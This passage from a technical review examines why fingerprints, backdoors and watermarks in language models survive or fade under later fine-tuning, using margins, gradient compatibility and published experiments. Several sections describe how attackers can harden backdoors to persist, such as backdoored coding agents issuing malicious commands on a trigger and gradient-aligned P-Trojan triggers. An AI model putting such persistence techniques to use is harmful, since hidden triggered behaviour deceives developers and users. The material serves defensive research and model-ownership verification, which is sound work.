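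*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that SFT causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, and explains this with a simple mathematical model. SFT tries to cover all the answers in its training data, while reinforcement learning concentrates on answers that earn a high reward. Reinforcement learning can forget more than SFT when the original model's answers form a single cluster. But when they form several clusters, which is probably more realistic for language models, reinforcement learning can move one cluster towards the new task and leave the others mostly intact.

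A backdoor might survive in a similar way if changing it would not improve performance on the new task. This is a hypothesis, because both papers studied general forgetting rather than hidden triggers.

Whether a backdoor survives could also depend on which weights change. Reinforcement learning left most weights unchanged in the models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined. A backdoor that relied mainly on the unchanged weights might survive, but nobody has shown that backdoors are stored there.

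A direct test would take several copies of a model just after the backdoor was planted and train them without the trigger in one of three ways: SFT on outside answers, SFT on the model's own correct answers, or reinforcement learning. It would then compare the copies at equal performance on the new task, and again after equal changes to the weights. If SFT on the model's own answers and reinforcement learning both preserved more of the backdoor than SFT on outside answers, the source of the answers would be the likely cause. If the differences disappeared when the weight changes were equal, the backdoor's apparent survival under reinforcement learning would mostly reflect how little that training had changed the model.

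## Why do some items last much longer than others?

Two fingerprints inserted in the same training run may both work at first, yet only one may still work after the same later fine-tuning. This depends partly on how firmly the model learned each one. It also depends on the direction of the later weight changes, the content of the new data, how unlikely the response was before insertion, and how many other items the model holds.

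### The lead over the closest rival

Greedy decoding produces a trained response as long as no other token has a higher score, or *logit*. The response's *margin* is its logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens, and the item fails when the margin drops below zero.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, the trained response with probability p and a rival with probability 1 − p. The lead is then

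$$m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A response with a probability of 0.95 leads by 2.9, and one with a probability of 0.55 leads by 0.2. If later training lowers every lead by 1, only the second response loses its place:

| Probability before | Lead before | Lead after | Probability after | Still produced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.31 | no |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0.87 | yes |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 0.97 | yes |
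| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 0.9997 | yes |

Probabilities close to 1 can hide these differences. For example, 0.99 and 0.9999 look almost the same, but the margin at 0.9999 is twice as large. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), which concerns the deliberate removal of memorised text, works with margins for this reason.

The fingerprints that the model forgot during fine-tuning in Nasery and colleagues' experiments fit this account, since straight after insertion it had assigned their responses lower probabilities than those of the surviving fingerprints. Before insertion, the forgotten fingerprints had keys and responses about as probable as those of the survivors. An owner therefore can't easily pick the durable pairs in advance, but can find the weak ones by checking every pair after insertion.

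An average loss can hide weakly learned pairs. Nasery and colleagues stop fingerprint training once the loss falls below 0.005. If that is an average over 1,000 pairs, 990 of them could have a loss of 0.001 while the other ten have a loss of 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of only 67 percent. Whether a response with several tokens survives depends on its weakest token, because greedy decoding goes wrong as soon as any one of them is no longer the most probable choice.

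Older research on memorised training examples supports this. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) added artificial examples to a model's training data, continued training without them, and measured how long an attacker could still tell that the model had seen them. Repeated examples stayed detectable for much longer. Examples that an image classifier had seen ten times were easier to detect after nearly 20,000 further training steps than examples it had seen once were after 200.

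The size of later training updates also mattered. The image classifier's learning rate dropped to a tenth partway through training, and it forgot examples added just before the drop much more slowly than those added just after. The earlier examples had changed the weights at the full rate, and all training after the drop changed them at a tenth of it. In a language model with 110 million parameters, strings of random tokens became undetectable within 10,000 steps, but the model had barely learned them, so this is weak evidence of how long a firmly trained fingerprint would last.

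A response can lose its lead long before the association behind it disappears. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a study of models trained on an artificial grammar, distinguishes fast suppression of behaviour from a slower drift in the model's internal representations. In the table above, the response that fell to 0.31 is still far more likely than a random token, and a little training in the other direction would restore its lead.

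### With or against the item

Fine-tuning doesn't lower every lead by the same amount, and it can raise some of them. Let L(θ) be the item's loss, −log p(response | key), in a model with weights θ. Its gradient, g_item, lists how fast this loss rises as each weight rises. The developer's new training has a loss and a gradient of its own, g_new, and one step changes the weights from θ to θ − ηg_new, where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the change in the item's loss is approximately its gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

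$$L(\theta - \eta g_{new}) - L(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_{item}\cdot g_{new}$$

The inner product on the right multiplies the two gradients' entries for each weight and adds up the results. The step that improves the model at the new task strengthens the item if this sum is positive and weakens it if the sum is negative.

Consider a model with just two weights. The item's gradient is (3, 4), the training gradient is (−1, 0), and the learning rate is 0.1. The step raises the first weight by 0.1 and leaves the second alone. Since the item's loss rises by 3 for each unit of the first weight, it goes up by 0.3:

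$$-0.1 \times (3 \times (-1) + 4 \times 0) = 0.3$$

Reversing the training gradient to (1, 0) lowers the item's loss by 0.3 instead. A training gradient of (4, −3) has an inner product of 12 − 12 = 0 with the item's gradient, so the loss stays about the same, even though the weights move five times as far as in the first case.

For a single layer with the output Wx, the inner product splits into two factors:

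$$g_{item}\cdot g_{new} = (d_{item}\cdot d_{new})\,(x_{key}\cdot x_{new})$$

Here d_item and d_new are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the layer's output. The second factor is the similarity between the two inputs, which determines how strongly new training affects an old association. The first factor determines whether that effect helps or harms the association, and it is positive if the same change in output would lower both losses.

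*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) tested whether gradient direction affects how much ordinary knowledge a model forgets. Among test questions whose gradients conflicted with the new training, it compared the third with the strongest conflict to the third with the weakest. Fine-tuning made a model with 1.5 billion parameters forget 48.9 percent of the strongly conflicting questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, and 1.4 percent of the weakly conflicting ones. The gap was smaller on medical questions, where the model forgot 62.8 percent of the strongly conflicting questions and 20.6 percent of the weakly conflicting ones, so a weak conflict did not always prevent forgetting.

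### Strength and compatibility in a backdoored agent

Zhan and colleagues turned the two ideas into measurements for their coding agents. *Strength* rises as the backdoor's loss falls:

$$S = -\ln(L + \epsilon)$$

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. For a one-token response that the model is almost certain to give, S is nearly the same as the lead in the two-token example. A malicious command has many tokens and the loss is an average over many inputs, so S mainly reflects the weakest of them.

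*Gradient compatibility* is the part of the new training gradient that lies along the backdoor's own gradient:

$$C = \frac{g_{item}\cdot g_{new}}{\lVert g_{item}\rVert}$$

In the two-weight example, C is −3/5, or −0.6. Dividing by the length of the item's gradient keeps C from shrinking just because the model has learned the item well.

The researchers made many variants of one backdoored model that differed in these two properties, then gave them all the same SFT, with at least two runs per variant. Among variants with compatibility close to zero (between −0.009 and 0.008), attack success after SFT ranged from 23 percent for the weakest to as much as 95 percent for the strongest. The researchers also compared variants of nearly equal strength, at two levels of strength. At both levels, attack success generally rose with compatibility, with some exceptions.

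The same measurements may help explain why the 7-billion-parameter model kept more of its ordinary backdoor than the smaller and larger models did when the trigger was at a random position:

| Model size | Strength before SFT | Compatibility before SFT | Attack success after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 30 billion | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |

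The middle model had both the greatest strength and the least unfavourable compatibility. Three models are too few to tell which of the two mattered, and gradients from models of different sizes may not be comparable.

In the sweeps, the researchers could hold one property only roughly constant while changing the other, because both depend on the same weights. They also used an earlier version of their data, in which the clean examples set aside for the attacker's training shared 470 complete records with the developer's SFT data. This overlap could have made some variants look more compatible with the developer's training than a real attacker could make them.

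The formula is also reliable only for a small step, and the developer took 3,000 steps, each of which slightly changed both gradients. In the two-token case, the loss changes by about 1 − p for each unit of lead, which is 0.05 for the response at 0.95 and 0.45 for the one at 0.55. Losing a full unit of lead raises their losses by more than this, 0.08 and 0.57, because an item's gradient grows as the item weakens. Strength and direction are therefore not really separate causes. A strong item starts with a small gradient, so its loss at first responds little to any training, but it becomes more sensitive as its lead shrinks.

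### Two triggers for the same backdoor

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) also tested the effect of direction, by changing the trigger. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, they trained small models to judge whether film reviews were positive, with a backdoor that made the models refuse to answer when a trigger appeared. One trigger consisted of rare tokens. The other, called P-Trojan, consisted of tokens chosen so that training on the backdoor and training on clean reviews would produce similar gradients.

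They measured the similarity on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the gradients point in exactly the same direction. Both triggers worked every time at first in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on clean reviews, the results were:

| Trigger | Gradient similarity | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rare tokens | 0.20 | 100% | 70% |
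| P-Trojan | 0.60 | 100% | 100% |

The comparison fits the theory, but it has only two points, and the triggers may differ in other ways. In the rare-token result, the similarity was positive (0.20), so the first-order formula predicts that clean training would strengthen the backdoor. Instead, the backdoor lost almost a third of its effect. This may be because the similarity changed during training. The researchers also calculated the similarity from the activations in the model's last layer rather than from all the weights, so it isn't the exact quantity in the formula.

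The researchers also tried a third kind of trigger, chosen to make the refusal as likely as possible rather than to align the gradients. Before further fine-tuning, it worked every time in all three models. After the same fine-tuning, its success rate was 91 percent in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 77 percent in the 1-billion-parameter model, and 4 percent in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. P-Trojan's success rate stayed at 100 percent in all three.

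Conversely, a backdoor that often fails at first can keep all of its effect. When the researchers inserted a backdoor into the 1.5-billion-parameter model by editing its weights directly, the attack succeeded 53 percent of the time before the clean fine-tuning and 54 percent after it. One possible explanation is that the edit made the refusal much more probable than the alternatives on about half the inputs, but not more probable than them on the rest. The success rate alone can't confirm this, and the researchers did not report the probabilities.

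### Backdoors built to last

If strength and compatibility help a backdoor survive, an attacker can try to increase both before releasing the model. Zhan and colleagues did this with their coding agents, using the stricter version of their data. In their setup, the attacker knew what kind of work the agent would do and which software would run it, but had no access to the developer's training data.

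| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after SFT | Strengthened backdoor, after SFT | Ordinary backdoor, after RL | Strengthened backdoor, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 21% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 74% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 37% | 8% | 36% |

These figures are for triggers at a random position. With the trigger at the earliest possible position, the 7-billion-parameter model's attack success after reinforcement learning rose from 2 to 42 percent, while the smallest model's stayed at 1 percent or less. The strengthened backdoor did not make the finished agent noticeably less useful than the ordinary one did. The finished 7-billion-parameter model solved 27 of 300 software repair tasks with either backdoor.

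Zhan and colleagues also tested P-Trojan's approach on the same kind of agent, using the earlier, overlapping data. After SFT, the attack success rate was 40 percent for the ordinary backdoor, 52 percent with a trigger chosen for gradient similarity, 80 percent with the strengthened model, and 100 percent with both the chosen trigger and the strengthened model. They have not repeated the comparison with the stricter data, under which the ordinary backdoor survived only half as often. The 100 percent figure is therefore probably too high for an attacker who shares no data with the developer.

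A developer therefore can't infer from experiments on ordinary backdoors how much later training would weaken a deliberately hardened one. Fingerprint owners can also prepare their fingerprints for later training, as Nasery and colleagues did with meta-learning.

### Distance from the new data

If the new training examples produce very different activations from the key, the second factor in the single-layer formula is close to zero and the item should hardly change. Nasery and colleagues have two results that fit this. In the first, they compared two sets of fingerprints with random responses, one with keys made of random words and the other with keys in natural English. More of the fingerprints with random keys survived fine-tuning on Alpaca. Ordinary instructions look nothing like a string of unrelated words, so training on them probably does little to change how the model responds to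 such strings.

In the second, they fine-tuned on the mathematics problems in MathInstruct instead of Alpaca, and more of their Perinucleus fingerprints survived. This happened both with 50,000 MathInstruct examples, about the size of Alpaca, and with the full dataset, which is about four times as large, so the content of the new data mattered more than its quantity.

A hidden trigger itself distances a behaviour from later training data, because ordinary data doesn't contain the trigger. Zhan and colleagues built two variants in which the malicious command no longer depended on the trigger, and the agent issued it on 87 and 99 percent of clean inputs. SFT reduced both rates to zero within its first pass through the data. The developer's examples showed the normal response to clean inputs, so they trained directly against the backdoor. Both variants also had negative compatibility, so the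 experiment can't show which of the two factors removed the behaviour.

Research on invented or obscure facts gives a more complicated picture. Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, trained Llama-3-8B on sets of 2,000 items until it recalled all of them. One set paired random eight-character strings, and two others, from the collections PopQA and TriviaQA, contained questions that the model had been unable to answer. They then trained the model on something else and tested how many items it still got exactly right:

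| Later training | Random strings | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short facts (LAMA) | 2.1% | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 24.4% | 19.0% | 9.4% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 27.3% | 92.4% | 87.6% |
| General conversations (UltraChat) | 66.6% | 48.5% | 67.6% |

Learning more short facts did the most damage, as expected from the distance argument. The researchers explain the pattern with the same first-order formula as Zhan and colleagues. But subject matter alone is a poor measure of distance. GSM8K and MATH are both sets of maths problems, yet the model kept about 9 percent of the TriviaQA answers after training on one and 88 percent after training on the other.

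After later training on facts, recall averaged across four sets of those facts was 13.5 percent for the random strings, 47.0 percent for PopQA and 39.8 percent for TriviaQA. This seems to contradict Nasery and colleagues' experiment, in which random keys were durable. But the random strings did much better after later training on general conversations, the closest match here to Alpaca. They survived more often than the PopQA answers and about as often as the TriviaQA ones. Nasery and colleagues also required only one correct token, while Chen, Geng and colleagues required a whole random string, which takes several tokens that the model would otherwise have been unlikely to produce.

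Some of the lost items may still have been in the weights. When Chen, Geng and colleagues mixed a tenth of the original items into later training on material other than facts, recall rose from 40.1 to 83.9 percent. Perfect recall of the repeated tenth would have raised it only to about 46 percent, so the mixing must also have improved recall of items that were not repeated. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had stored associations it could no longer retrieve. But the repeated items were present throughout the later training, so they could instead have prevented the loss.

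### Responses that were unlikely from the start

Perinucleus responses survive far more often than random ones, and the lead helps explain why. In the earlier example, "Deutsch" started 2.9 behind "German", while a random token might start 15.8 behind. If fingerprint training gives each a lead of 3, it has moved "Deutsch" by 5.9 and the random token by 18.8.

If later training undoes a fifth of every such change, "Deutsch" loses 1.2 and still leads by 1.8, while the random token loses 3.8 and falls 0.8 behind. The equal fraction is a simplification, but training on ordinary text does tend to reinforce ordinary continuations, and a random response has to outscore a stronger ordinary continuation than "Deutsch" does.

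Nasery and colleagues also tested smaller differences in likelihood. They used models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to choose Perinucleus responses, then inserted these fingerprints into a model with 8 billion. Before insertion, the 8-billion-parameter model typically gave its own choices a probability of about 0.6 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model's choices and 0.2 percent for the 1-billion-parameter model's. The fingerprints chosen by the smaller models harmed the larger model's usefulness no more than its own did, but fewer of them survived fine-tuning.

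That seems to clash with the finding that the original model's probabilities hardly distinguished the forgotten fingerprints from the surviving ones. The likely reason is that all the responses within a set came from the same narrow band just outside the nucleus. Differences that small may matter less than how well the model happened to learn each pair. The average starting probability differs between sets, so the effect becomes visible when sets are compared.

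### Crowding

Competition for the same limited change to the weights could weaken each fingerprint. As an idealised case, suppose the weights can move only a fixed total distance, and each of M fingerprints needs a change at right angles to all the others. If these changes are equal in size, each is 1/√M of the total distance, by Pythagoras' theorem. Going from 1,024 to 8,192 fingerprints would leave each with about 35 percent of the change it had before, and so with a smaller lead.

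Real regularisers reduce movement without preventing it, and real fingerprints overlap, so the numbers will differ. But Nasery and colleagues still observed the predicted effect. When they inserted more fingerprints, the average probability of the trained response right after insertion was lower, so a larger share of the fingerprints were close to failing. Survival declined more steeply for random responses, which could lose less probability before failing.

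*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that forgetting depends on how the trainer optimises the model even when there is enough capacity, so crowding may not be just a lack of storage. The paper also considers the possibility that a small model that has trained on a very large dataset might be unable to learn anything new without overwriting something old.

The fingerprint results give little support to the storage explanation. Of 8,192 fingerprints, a model with 1 billion parameters kept close to half, and one with 8 billion kept a little over 60 percent. With 1,024 fingerprints, the smaller models kept a larger share than the biggest one. If storage were the main limit, a model with an eighth of the parameters should have done much worse. The limit on how far the weights could move seems to be the better explanation, especially as nearly all of 1,024 fingerprints survived without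 the regularisers.

### When the causes conflict

New data that resembles an item's input can either erase the item or protect it. Training on the most similar data usually did the most damage to the memorised facts. However, training on clean film reviews did not damage the P-Trojan backdoor. When Cui, Han and colleagues then fine-tuned their 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming, attack success fell to 67 percent without reviews in the training data, but stayed at 100 percent when they mixed clean reviews back in to preserve the model's original skill. The single-layer formula allows for both outcomes, because similar inputs magnify the effect of new training, whether that training weakens the item or strengthens it.

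Unusual examples also give opposite results, depending on the test. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) counted how often each picture went from a correct label to a wrong one while image classifiers were being trained. Forgotten pictures tended to have uncommon features, and pictures learned later were forgotten more often (a correlation of 0.56). Jagielski and colleagues found that difficult examples faded more slowly than easy ones, but they measured whether an attacker could detect that the model had seen an example, not whether the model still labelled it correctly. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) notes that a model can perform badly on a memorised example and still reveal that it was in the training data. A fingerprint owner needs the model to keep giving the response itself, so the slow fading of detectable traces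 gives little assurance that a fingerprint will last.

For owners, the most practical conflict is between durability and secrecy. A key made of random words is unlike the data most people train on, which helps it last but also makes it easy to recognise. Wang and colleagues measured perplexity, a score for how poorly a language model predicts a text. They found that gibberish keys scored far above normal user inputs, while their own natural-language keys scored about the same as those inputs. The operator of a suspect service could refuse to answer any prompt with an extremely high score.

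Even with natural wording, an operator who holds the weights may detect a backdoor by looking at the model's internal activations. Cui, Han and colleagues ran a detector of this kind on a model with their durable backdoor, and it caught 99 percent of the triggered inputs. It also flagged 10 percent of the clean inputs, so a service that blocked everything flagged would turn away those ordinary requests too.

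## Do statistical watermarks and implanted facts last longer than memorised pairs?

An owner can spread the evidence over everything the model writes on some subject, rather than relying on memorised pairs, so that it doesn't depend on any single reply. The evidence can be a bias in word choice, a habit of phrasing, or knowledge of invented people and things. Some of these signals have survived all the later training their inventors tried, but others with very similar designs faded within a few hundred training steps.

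### How a watermark gets into the weights

Gloaguen and colleagues put a red-green watermark into a model's French by training the model to imitate an altered copy of itself. The copy, called the teacher, keeps its original weights. At each position in a French text, the training does the following:

1. A secret key and the previous token determine which quarter of the vocabulary is green.
2. The teacher computes a score for every possible next token, and the training program adds 4 to the scores of the green ones.
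3. The program adjusts the model's weights so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's altered ones.

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, summed over the text. A second loss, applied to other material that is half instructions and half web pages, penalises any token that becomes more probable than it was in the original model. After 2,500 training steps on about 82 million tokens, which cost about $6 in computing, the model favours green tokens in French by itself.

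Adding 4 to a token's score multiplies its weight by e⁴, or about 55, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. If the green tokens start with a quarter of the probability, they end up with 95 percent. But if the model gives a red token a probability of 99.9 percent, the green tokens rise only from 0.1 to about 5 percent. Text with many possible continuations therefore carries a much stronger watermark than text, such as a calculation, that has few.

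### How the signal adds up

To check a suspect model, the owner collects its replies, uses the key to work out each token's colour, and counts. Without a watermark, about 25 percent of tokens should be green. The z-score shows how far the observed share ĝ is from that, compared with the variation that chance would produce in n tokens:

$$z = \frac{\hat{g} - 0.25}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / n}}$$

Gloaguen and colleagues accept a false positive rate of one in 1,000, which requires a z-score of about 3.1.

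Suppose later training has weakened the watermark until only 25.5 percent of tokens are green. For one reply of 200 tokens,

$$z = \frac{0.005}{0.0306} \approx 0.16$$

An unmarked model would score at least this high in about 44 percent of tests, so the reply is useless as evidence. For 1,000 such replies, or 200,000 tokens,

$$z = \frac{0.005}{0.00097} \approx 5.2$$

An unmarked model would reach that score less than once in a million tests. The watermark is just as weak in each reply, but the z-score grows with the square root of the number of tokens.

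The real gain is smaller because the detector counts each pair of neighbouring tokens only once. The same pair always gets the same colour, so a repeat adds no evidence. If half of the 200,000 tokens were repeats and the rest were still 25.5 percent green, z would be 3.7. If three quarters were repeats, z would be 2.6 and the check would fail.

An owner can check for a watermark in French by asking any question in French, but can check for ten memorised pairs only by sending the same ten keys again.

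### A watermark that appears only in French

Gloaguen and colleagues tested their watermark in the same three chat models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) in which older fingerprints had mostly failed. They repeated the same fine-tuning and added separate runs on real users' French conversations with chatbots. After each of the 24 fine-tunings, they checked for the watermark five times, using 1,000 questions per check, and found it in all 120 checks.

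Training on the French conversations was the hardest test, because it taught the models to write French without the watermark. After full fine-tuning, 100 replies from the 8-billion-parameter model were still enough to detect the watermark.

The researchers also put a watermark for health-related text into a 3-billion-parameter base model. They then trained the model as a chat assistant with one pass over Alpaca and still found the watermark in its answers to 1,000 health questions.

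Most of the other fine-tuning data was in English. The marked models write English almost exactly as they did before they were marked, so training on ordinary English does not directly oppose their preference for green tokens in French. By contrast, when a watermark applies to all text, every ordinary English sentence is an example of writing without it.

An experiment on the 3-billion-parameter model fits this explanation. After full fine-tuning on Alpaca, Dolly or mathematics, a watermark on all text faded more than the French one. The comparison somewhat favours the French watermark, because the researchers tested both on French questions and only about a third of the general watermark's training was in French.

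The French watermark lowers the quality of the models' French. GPT-5-mini graded French replies from 0 to 10, and the 8-billion-parameter model's average fell from 6.90 to 4.82. The smallest model's average fell from 5.10 to 3.18, and its advice on fixing a dripping tap includes the phrase "un little tube PVC". Accuracy on a French benchmark fell by only one to three percentage points, so the watermark damages the models' writing more than their knowledge.

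A weaker bias does less harm but takes more questions to detect. With 1,000 questions, the researchers could detect every strength they tried before any further fine-tuning. They did not report whether the weakest biases survive fine-tuning.

The owner also has to keep the choice of French secret. An operator who knows about it can refuse questions in French, though this would turn away French-speaking users. The check itself may reveal the choice, since an operator with few such users might notice 1,000 questions in French.

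### Why watermarks on all text seem to fade

Watermarking all of a model's text is more ambitious, because it is meant to show whether a particular text came from the model or a later version of it. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested several such watermarks in Llama-2-7B and concluded that none was durable.

They trained the marked models further, had them continue 100 news articles by 200 tokens each, and tested each continuation separately. The table shows the percentage of continuations in which the test still detected a red-green watermark, using a threshold that would also flag 5 percent of unmarked texts. Before the extra training, the test detected the watermark in 99 percent.

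| Later training | LoRA, 500 steps | LoRA, 2,500 steps | Full, 500 steps | Full, 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 76% | 52% | 35% | 22% |
| Mathematics problems | 99% | 99% | 75% | 55% |

Training on mathematics did less damage to the watermark in news text but weakened it considerably in mathematical text. Again, the watermark faded most in the kind of writing that the later training covered.

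Even with the worst result in the table, a model owner could still detect the watermark by combining texts. If the z-scores of individual texts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a detection rate of 22 percent at this threshold implies an average z-score of about 0.9, or about 27.7 percent green tokens. Thirteen such texts together would pass the stricter one-in-1,000 threshold used for the French watermark. Repeated pairs would raise the true number, but an owner who can collect 1,000 replies has far more than enough.

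Both conclusions can therefore be correct. The owner of a model can keep asking it questions to get more text to test, while a newspaper that wants to know whether a model wrote one short article has only that article. The French watermark also started with a stronger bias (4 rather than 2), and most of the later training was in another language.

More training on the watermark makes it last longer. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* compared copies of the small model GPT-2 that had learned the watermark from 40 million or 9 billion tokens. After 2,500 further steps on web text, the detection rate was 73 percent for the copy with less watermark training and 84 percent for the copy with more. After the same number of steps on mathematics, the rates were 66 and 91 percent, respectively. A developer would need more than 200 times as much training to get this partial improvement.

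### What OpenStamp improves

In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) watermark a model by changing only its final matrix, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. They prepare 254 green lists of tokens and add a second matrix to the final one. The added matrix selects a blend of the lists based on the meaning of the text so far and raises the scores of the tokens on them.

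To test a text, the developer compares the probabilities that the marked and original models give to its T tokens:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_{marked}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p_{original}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

A high average suggests that the marked model wrote the text. The developer must keep the original final matrix private, so the method can't protect a model whose original weights are already public. The method also has no fixed false positive rate, because the usual score for unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it.

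In tests on two 7-billion-parameter models, OpenStamp faded during 2,500 steps of training on web text, but less than three rival watermarks did. Bakshi and colleagues also fine-tuned marked models on Alpaca. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, at a false positive rate of 1 percent:

| Watermark | News text detected | Replies to instructions detected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 100.0% | 69.9% |
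| Fixed random bias on token scores | 96.5% | 70.7% |
| Red-green watermark learned from a teacher | 95.2% | 9.0% |
| Random noise added to some weights | 77.5% | 30.1% |

OpenStamp did best on news text. On replies to instructions, the kind of text that Alpaca teaches, it matched the fixed bias, except in Mistral-7B, where it scored 45.4 percent and the fixed bias scored 58.9 percent.

Some of OpenStamp's apparent durability may come from the experimental set-up. The Alpaca training applied LoRA only to the model's inner layers, so it could not directly change OpenStamp or the fixed bias, which are both stored in the final layer. The web-text training included the final matrix, but it also used LoRA, and full fine-tuning had done much more damage to the watermarks in Llama-2-7B.

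OpenStamp's detector is also more sensitive than those designed for its three rivals. Bakshi and colleagues tested it on the rivals' texts from models that had not been trained further, and it raised the detection rate for all three. A more sensitive detector is useful to an owner, but it does not mean that the watermark itself fades more slowly.

### A habit of phrasing

PROSE, which Sun and colleagues introduced, uses sentence structure as the signal. The owner trains the model to end its answers to mathematics problems with a sentence that has one of four secret structures, such as "After combining the amounts, the result comes to 42." The words and numbers vary, but the grammatical relations stay the same. The training set consists of 500 marked answers and 500 ordinary instructions.

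To check a model, the owner asks it 100 new mathematics questions, and a second language model judges whether the final sentence of each answer has one of the secret structures. The owner claims the model if at least 22 of the answers pass.

Sun and colleagues report 57 successful detections in 57 tests, on three models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. The tests covered changes such as new system prompts, lower numerical precision, pruning and translation of the replies, but none involved further training.

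The researchers tested fine-tuning separately, on one 3-billion-parameter model. They used LoRA and the four datasets from the French watermark experiments, and ran the tests with a version of PROSE for mathematics and another for medical questions. Before fine-tuning, 98 percent of mathematics answers and 94 percent of medical answers had a secret structure. Afterwards, 87 to 99 percent of answers still had one in all eight cases. Unmarked models produced matching sentences in none of the mathematics answers and in 6 to 10 percent of the medical ones.

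This is strong evidence for that model, because the habit survived almost intact and the owner didn't need to pool a faint signal. In the same study, Sun and colleagues also trained an unmarked model on 1,000 of the marked model's answers, only 50 of them to mathematics questions, and 57 percent of its mathematics answers then had a secret structure. They used the same learning rate and LoRA settings as in the fine-tuning tests. If 50 examples can teach the habit, it is puzzling that 38,400 mathematics solutions from another source did so little to remove it.

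### Invented families and invented facts

*KinGuard* uses a private collection of more than 300 short texts about six members of two invented families. The owner trains the model on these texts for 300 epochs, then gives a suspect model the first half of each text and measures how closely its continuation matches the actual second half. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen family text gets a closer match than a randomly chosen text from outside the collection, so 50 percent means no difference.

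All three marked models scored 100 percent at first. After two epochs of LoRA fine-tuning, they scored:

| Model | Alpaca | ShareGPT | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 98% | 92% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 81% | 80% | 73% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 69% | 98% | 62% |

Even a score of 62 percent could be meaningful with enough texts. If the owner compared 300 family texts with 300 others, the score would vary by chance around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. But the unmarked model scored 55 percent, which suggests that the family texts may be slightly easier to continue than the others. A fair test would measure how far a suspect model exceeds 55 percent, and *KinGuard* sets no decision threshold.

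The paper describes its fingerprint as internalised knowledge, but its check gives higher scores for matching wording, and after 300 epochs a model may only have memorised the texts. Asking about the families in new words would be a better test of knowledge.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues tested whether implanted facts behave like knowledge. They examined whether a model applied an invented fact to related questions, and whether it held to the fact when asked to scrutinise its own answer or when someone argued against it. Many facts taught through synthetic documents passed. But the tests didn't involve further training, so they don't show whether an implanted fact, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F, would survive another round of fine-tuning.

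Cui, Wei and colleagues, who invented Heritage Pie, report that facts of this kind remained detectable after continued pre-training and SFT. But in Chen, Geng and colleagues' experiments, a model that had learned obscure facts from question-and-answer pairs forgot many of them. Nobody seems to have compared an invented fact taught through many varied documents with the same fact taught as a single pair, under the same later training.

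### Six designs after the same training

The closest thing to a direct comparison between spread-out signals and pairs comes from Sun and colleagues. They put PROSE and five other designs into separate copies of the same 3-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned each copy on the same four datasets:

| Design | Signal before fine-tuning | Signal afterwards | Times detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 98% of answers | at least 87% of answers | 4 of 4 |
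| CTCC | 95 of 95 test conversations | 95 of 95 each time | 4 of 4 |
| Instructional fingerprints | 8 of 8 keys | 0 to 2 keys | 3 of 4 |
| Chain & Hash | 7 of 10 keys | 1 to 6 keys | 2 of 4 |
| Red-green watermark in mathematics | p ≈ 0.0000002 | p between 0.001 and 0.34 | 1 of 4 |
| Perinucleus fingerprints with whole replies | 67% of 1,024 keys | 0 keys | 0 of 4 |

The watermark in this table follows Gloaguen and colleagues' design, but it did worse than two of the schemes based on pairs. It was at a disadvantage compared with the French original because mathematical text leaves less room for a bias in word choice, and because Sun and colleagues trained it with LoRA on an eighth as many text sequences, drawn from only 1,000 examples. The result still shows that confining a watermark to one domain does not make it durable if the model learned it weakly.

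CTCC, by contrast, is a backdoor, and it lost nothing when the model was trained again. The model gives its secret response when two turns of a conversation are related in a particular way, such as when one contradicts the other. Its training set contained 461 examples of that relation, so the model learned a general rule instead of a few exact prompts. Learning a general rule may matter more for survival than whether the signal is spread through ordinary text.

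Spread-out signals can therefore outlast memorised pairs, but they don't always. The best evidence comes from tests of the French watermark in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and of PROSE in one model with 3 billion. Their inventors ran these tests. In the only outside test of the watermark design, the watermark was still detectable after one in four fine-tunings. All of these experiments used supervised training on existing text, so they don't show how such signals would fare under reinforcement learning or in much larger models.

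## What can someone who sets out to remove the items achieve?

A few hundred training examples can remove every fingerprint from a model, even if the person training it doesn't know what the fingerprints are. So far, researchers have shown this only for schemes that embed about ten pairs or fewer, and the training can leave the model less capable. If someone knows only some of the items and trains against those, the number of others that also disappear depends on what the items have in common.

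### Removing fingerprints without knowing them

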